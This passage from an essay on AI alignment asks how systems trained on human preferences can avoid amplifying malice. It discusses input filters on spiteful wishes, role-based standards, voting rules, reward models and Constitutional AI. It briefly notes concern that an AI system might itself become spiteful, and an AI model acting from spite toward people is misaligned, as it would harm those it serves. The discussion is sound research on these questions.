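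This is an input filter, and the first condition by itself would resemble Harsanyi's original rule. The second lets people waive their protection, as Chang's priority for the Pareto principle does. Frank and Gus would each be glad for the council to count the other's hatred of him, because that would help to get the footbridge closed. Doctor Fischer's guests could agree to his party, but Tessa would not agree to let Simon's hatred count.

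The rule has two weak points. The first is that it allows wishes motivated by concern for someone's well-being. A persecutor who sincerely believes that pain will save heretics from hell is concerned about their well-being, so his wish to hurt them would pass. If his belief is false, correcting his preferences for misinformation would remove the wish, but designers would have to say that his religion is false. It would be safer to require Steve's approval for any wish that he be treated in a way he objects to, whatever the motive.

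It is also unclear which preferences are about Steve. Simon could say he only wants a quiet street. Cederborg's fanatics might say they have nothing against any individual and only want to live in a world where heresy is punished. They could then reintroduce their threat, unless a wish about heretics in general counts as a wish about each heretic. The rule must also cover people who can't yet approve of anything, because the lesser punishment in Cederborg's original example involves creating vast numbers of new minds and torturing them. Cederborg presents some control of this kind as necessary for a safe design, but far from sufficient.

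### Roles, norms and votes

Tan and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose assistant should aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, whether by adding them up or by bargaining over them. One reason is that a person's preferences may be morally unacceptable. Another is that preferences can be incomplete or change over time, so they don't always determine what an assistant should do. They propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role, or live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

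This handles Simon's request easily. A good human assistant would help him find a quieter bedroom but wouldn't help him ruin a neighbour, and she wouldn't need to add up anyone's utility to decide that. The same approach could guide a system that served the whole town. If the standards for deciding where shops may trade covered only noise, traffic and access, nobody's hatred would affect the decision. The system would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the planner who estimated journey times. But roles can also carry a society's prejudices. If a town expected its estate agents to steer a minority away from certain streets, a system that learned to be a good agent there would do the same.

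Tan and colleagues suggest combining machine learning with formal theories of moral reasoning, so that systems do more than copy such judgements. For example, some programs take a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, then compute the sets that a person could consistently accept. One argument might be that the town should move Tessa's shop because Simon wants it moved, and another might attack it by saying that he wants this only because it would hurt her. But as Tan and colleagues note, there may be several acceptable sets. Hare would attack the second argument in turn, and the program couldn't determine whether he or Harsanyi was right unless somebody specified which attack succeeded.

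They also criticize designers' common assumption that preferences are purely self-regarding, because malice still affects the data when the model leaves it out. The assumption excludes both a parent's love and malice, so it looks like Harsanyi's later rule and might seem to solve the problem by accident. But if Simon gave up 5 units to move Tessa's shop, a system that assumed he cared only about himself would infer that he valued quiet at more than 5 units, and would count his hatred as a taste for quiet.

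Conitzer and colleagues think that social choice, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, should guide the use of diverse human feedback. It gives developers more rules to choose from, but under a voting rule, motives make no difference unless someone restricts which preferences count. In the example of the cruel joke, the sixty raters who liked it would also win a simple majority vote.

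It might help to have the sixty vote on a general rule against jokes that humiliate people, instead of rating one joke at a time. Some people who enjoy cruel jokes may not want a chatbot that tells them, especially if they might be its next target. Voting on a rule would also be closer to Gabriel's recommendation to look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. But a majority that felt safe from ridicule could still vote the rule down.

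### Refusals and training data

Today's chatbots mostly deal with malice in how they answer requests. A chatbot that refuses to tell anyone how to make a poison is using an output filter. If it refuses because the user has said whom he wants to poison, it is responding to a motive, as an input filter does. Neither refusal changes what the chatbot learned from raters during training.

Suppose developers train a reward model on ratings that include the sixty people's taste for humiliating jokes, and then block the most offensive jokes. The model will still score a mildly mocking joke above a harmless one if the same sixty people prefer it. The town that banned persecution had the same problem when it built its road through the minority's district. To prevent this, developers would have to change the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests filtering out human feedback that could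 select for spite, though its concern is that an AI system might itself become spiteful.

Some developers also train models using written principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to such principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. This could remove some of the raters' malice, because the revised answers depend on the principles as well as on what raters liked. A principle against demeaning people would count against the mocking joke even if nobody had thought to ban it.

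A commenter on Cederborg's post describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as a huge list of special cases that often contradict one another, and doubts that this approach would work for a superintelligent system. Contradictions may do limited damage in a chatbot that answers one person at a time, since it can use judgement and a bad answer affects few people. But a system that made decisions for a whole population would need a way to decide which principle takes priority when 60 people want something that 40 people dread.
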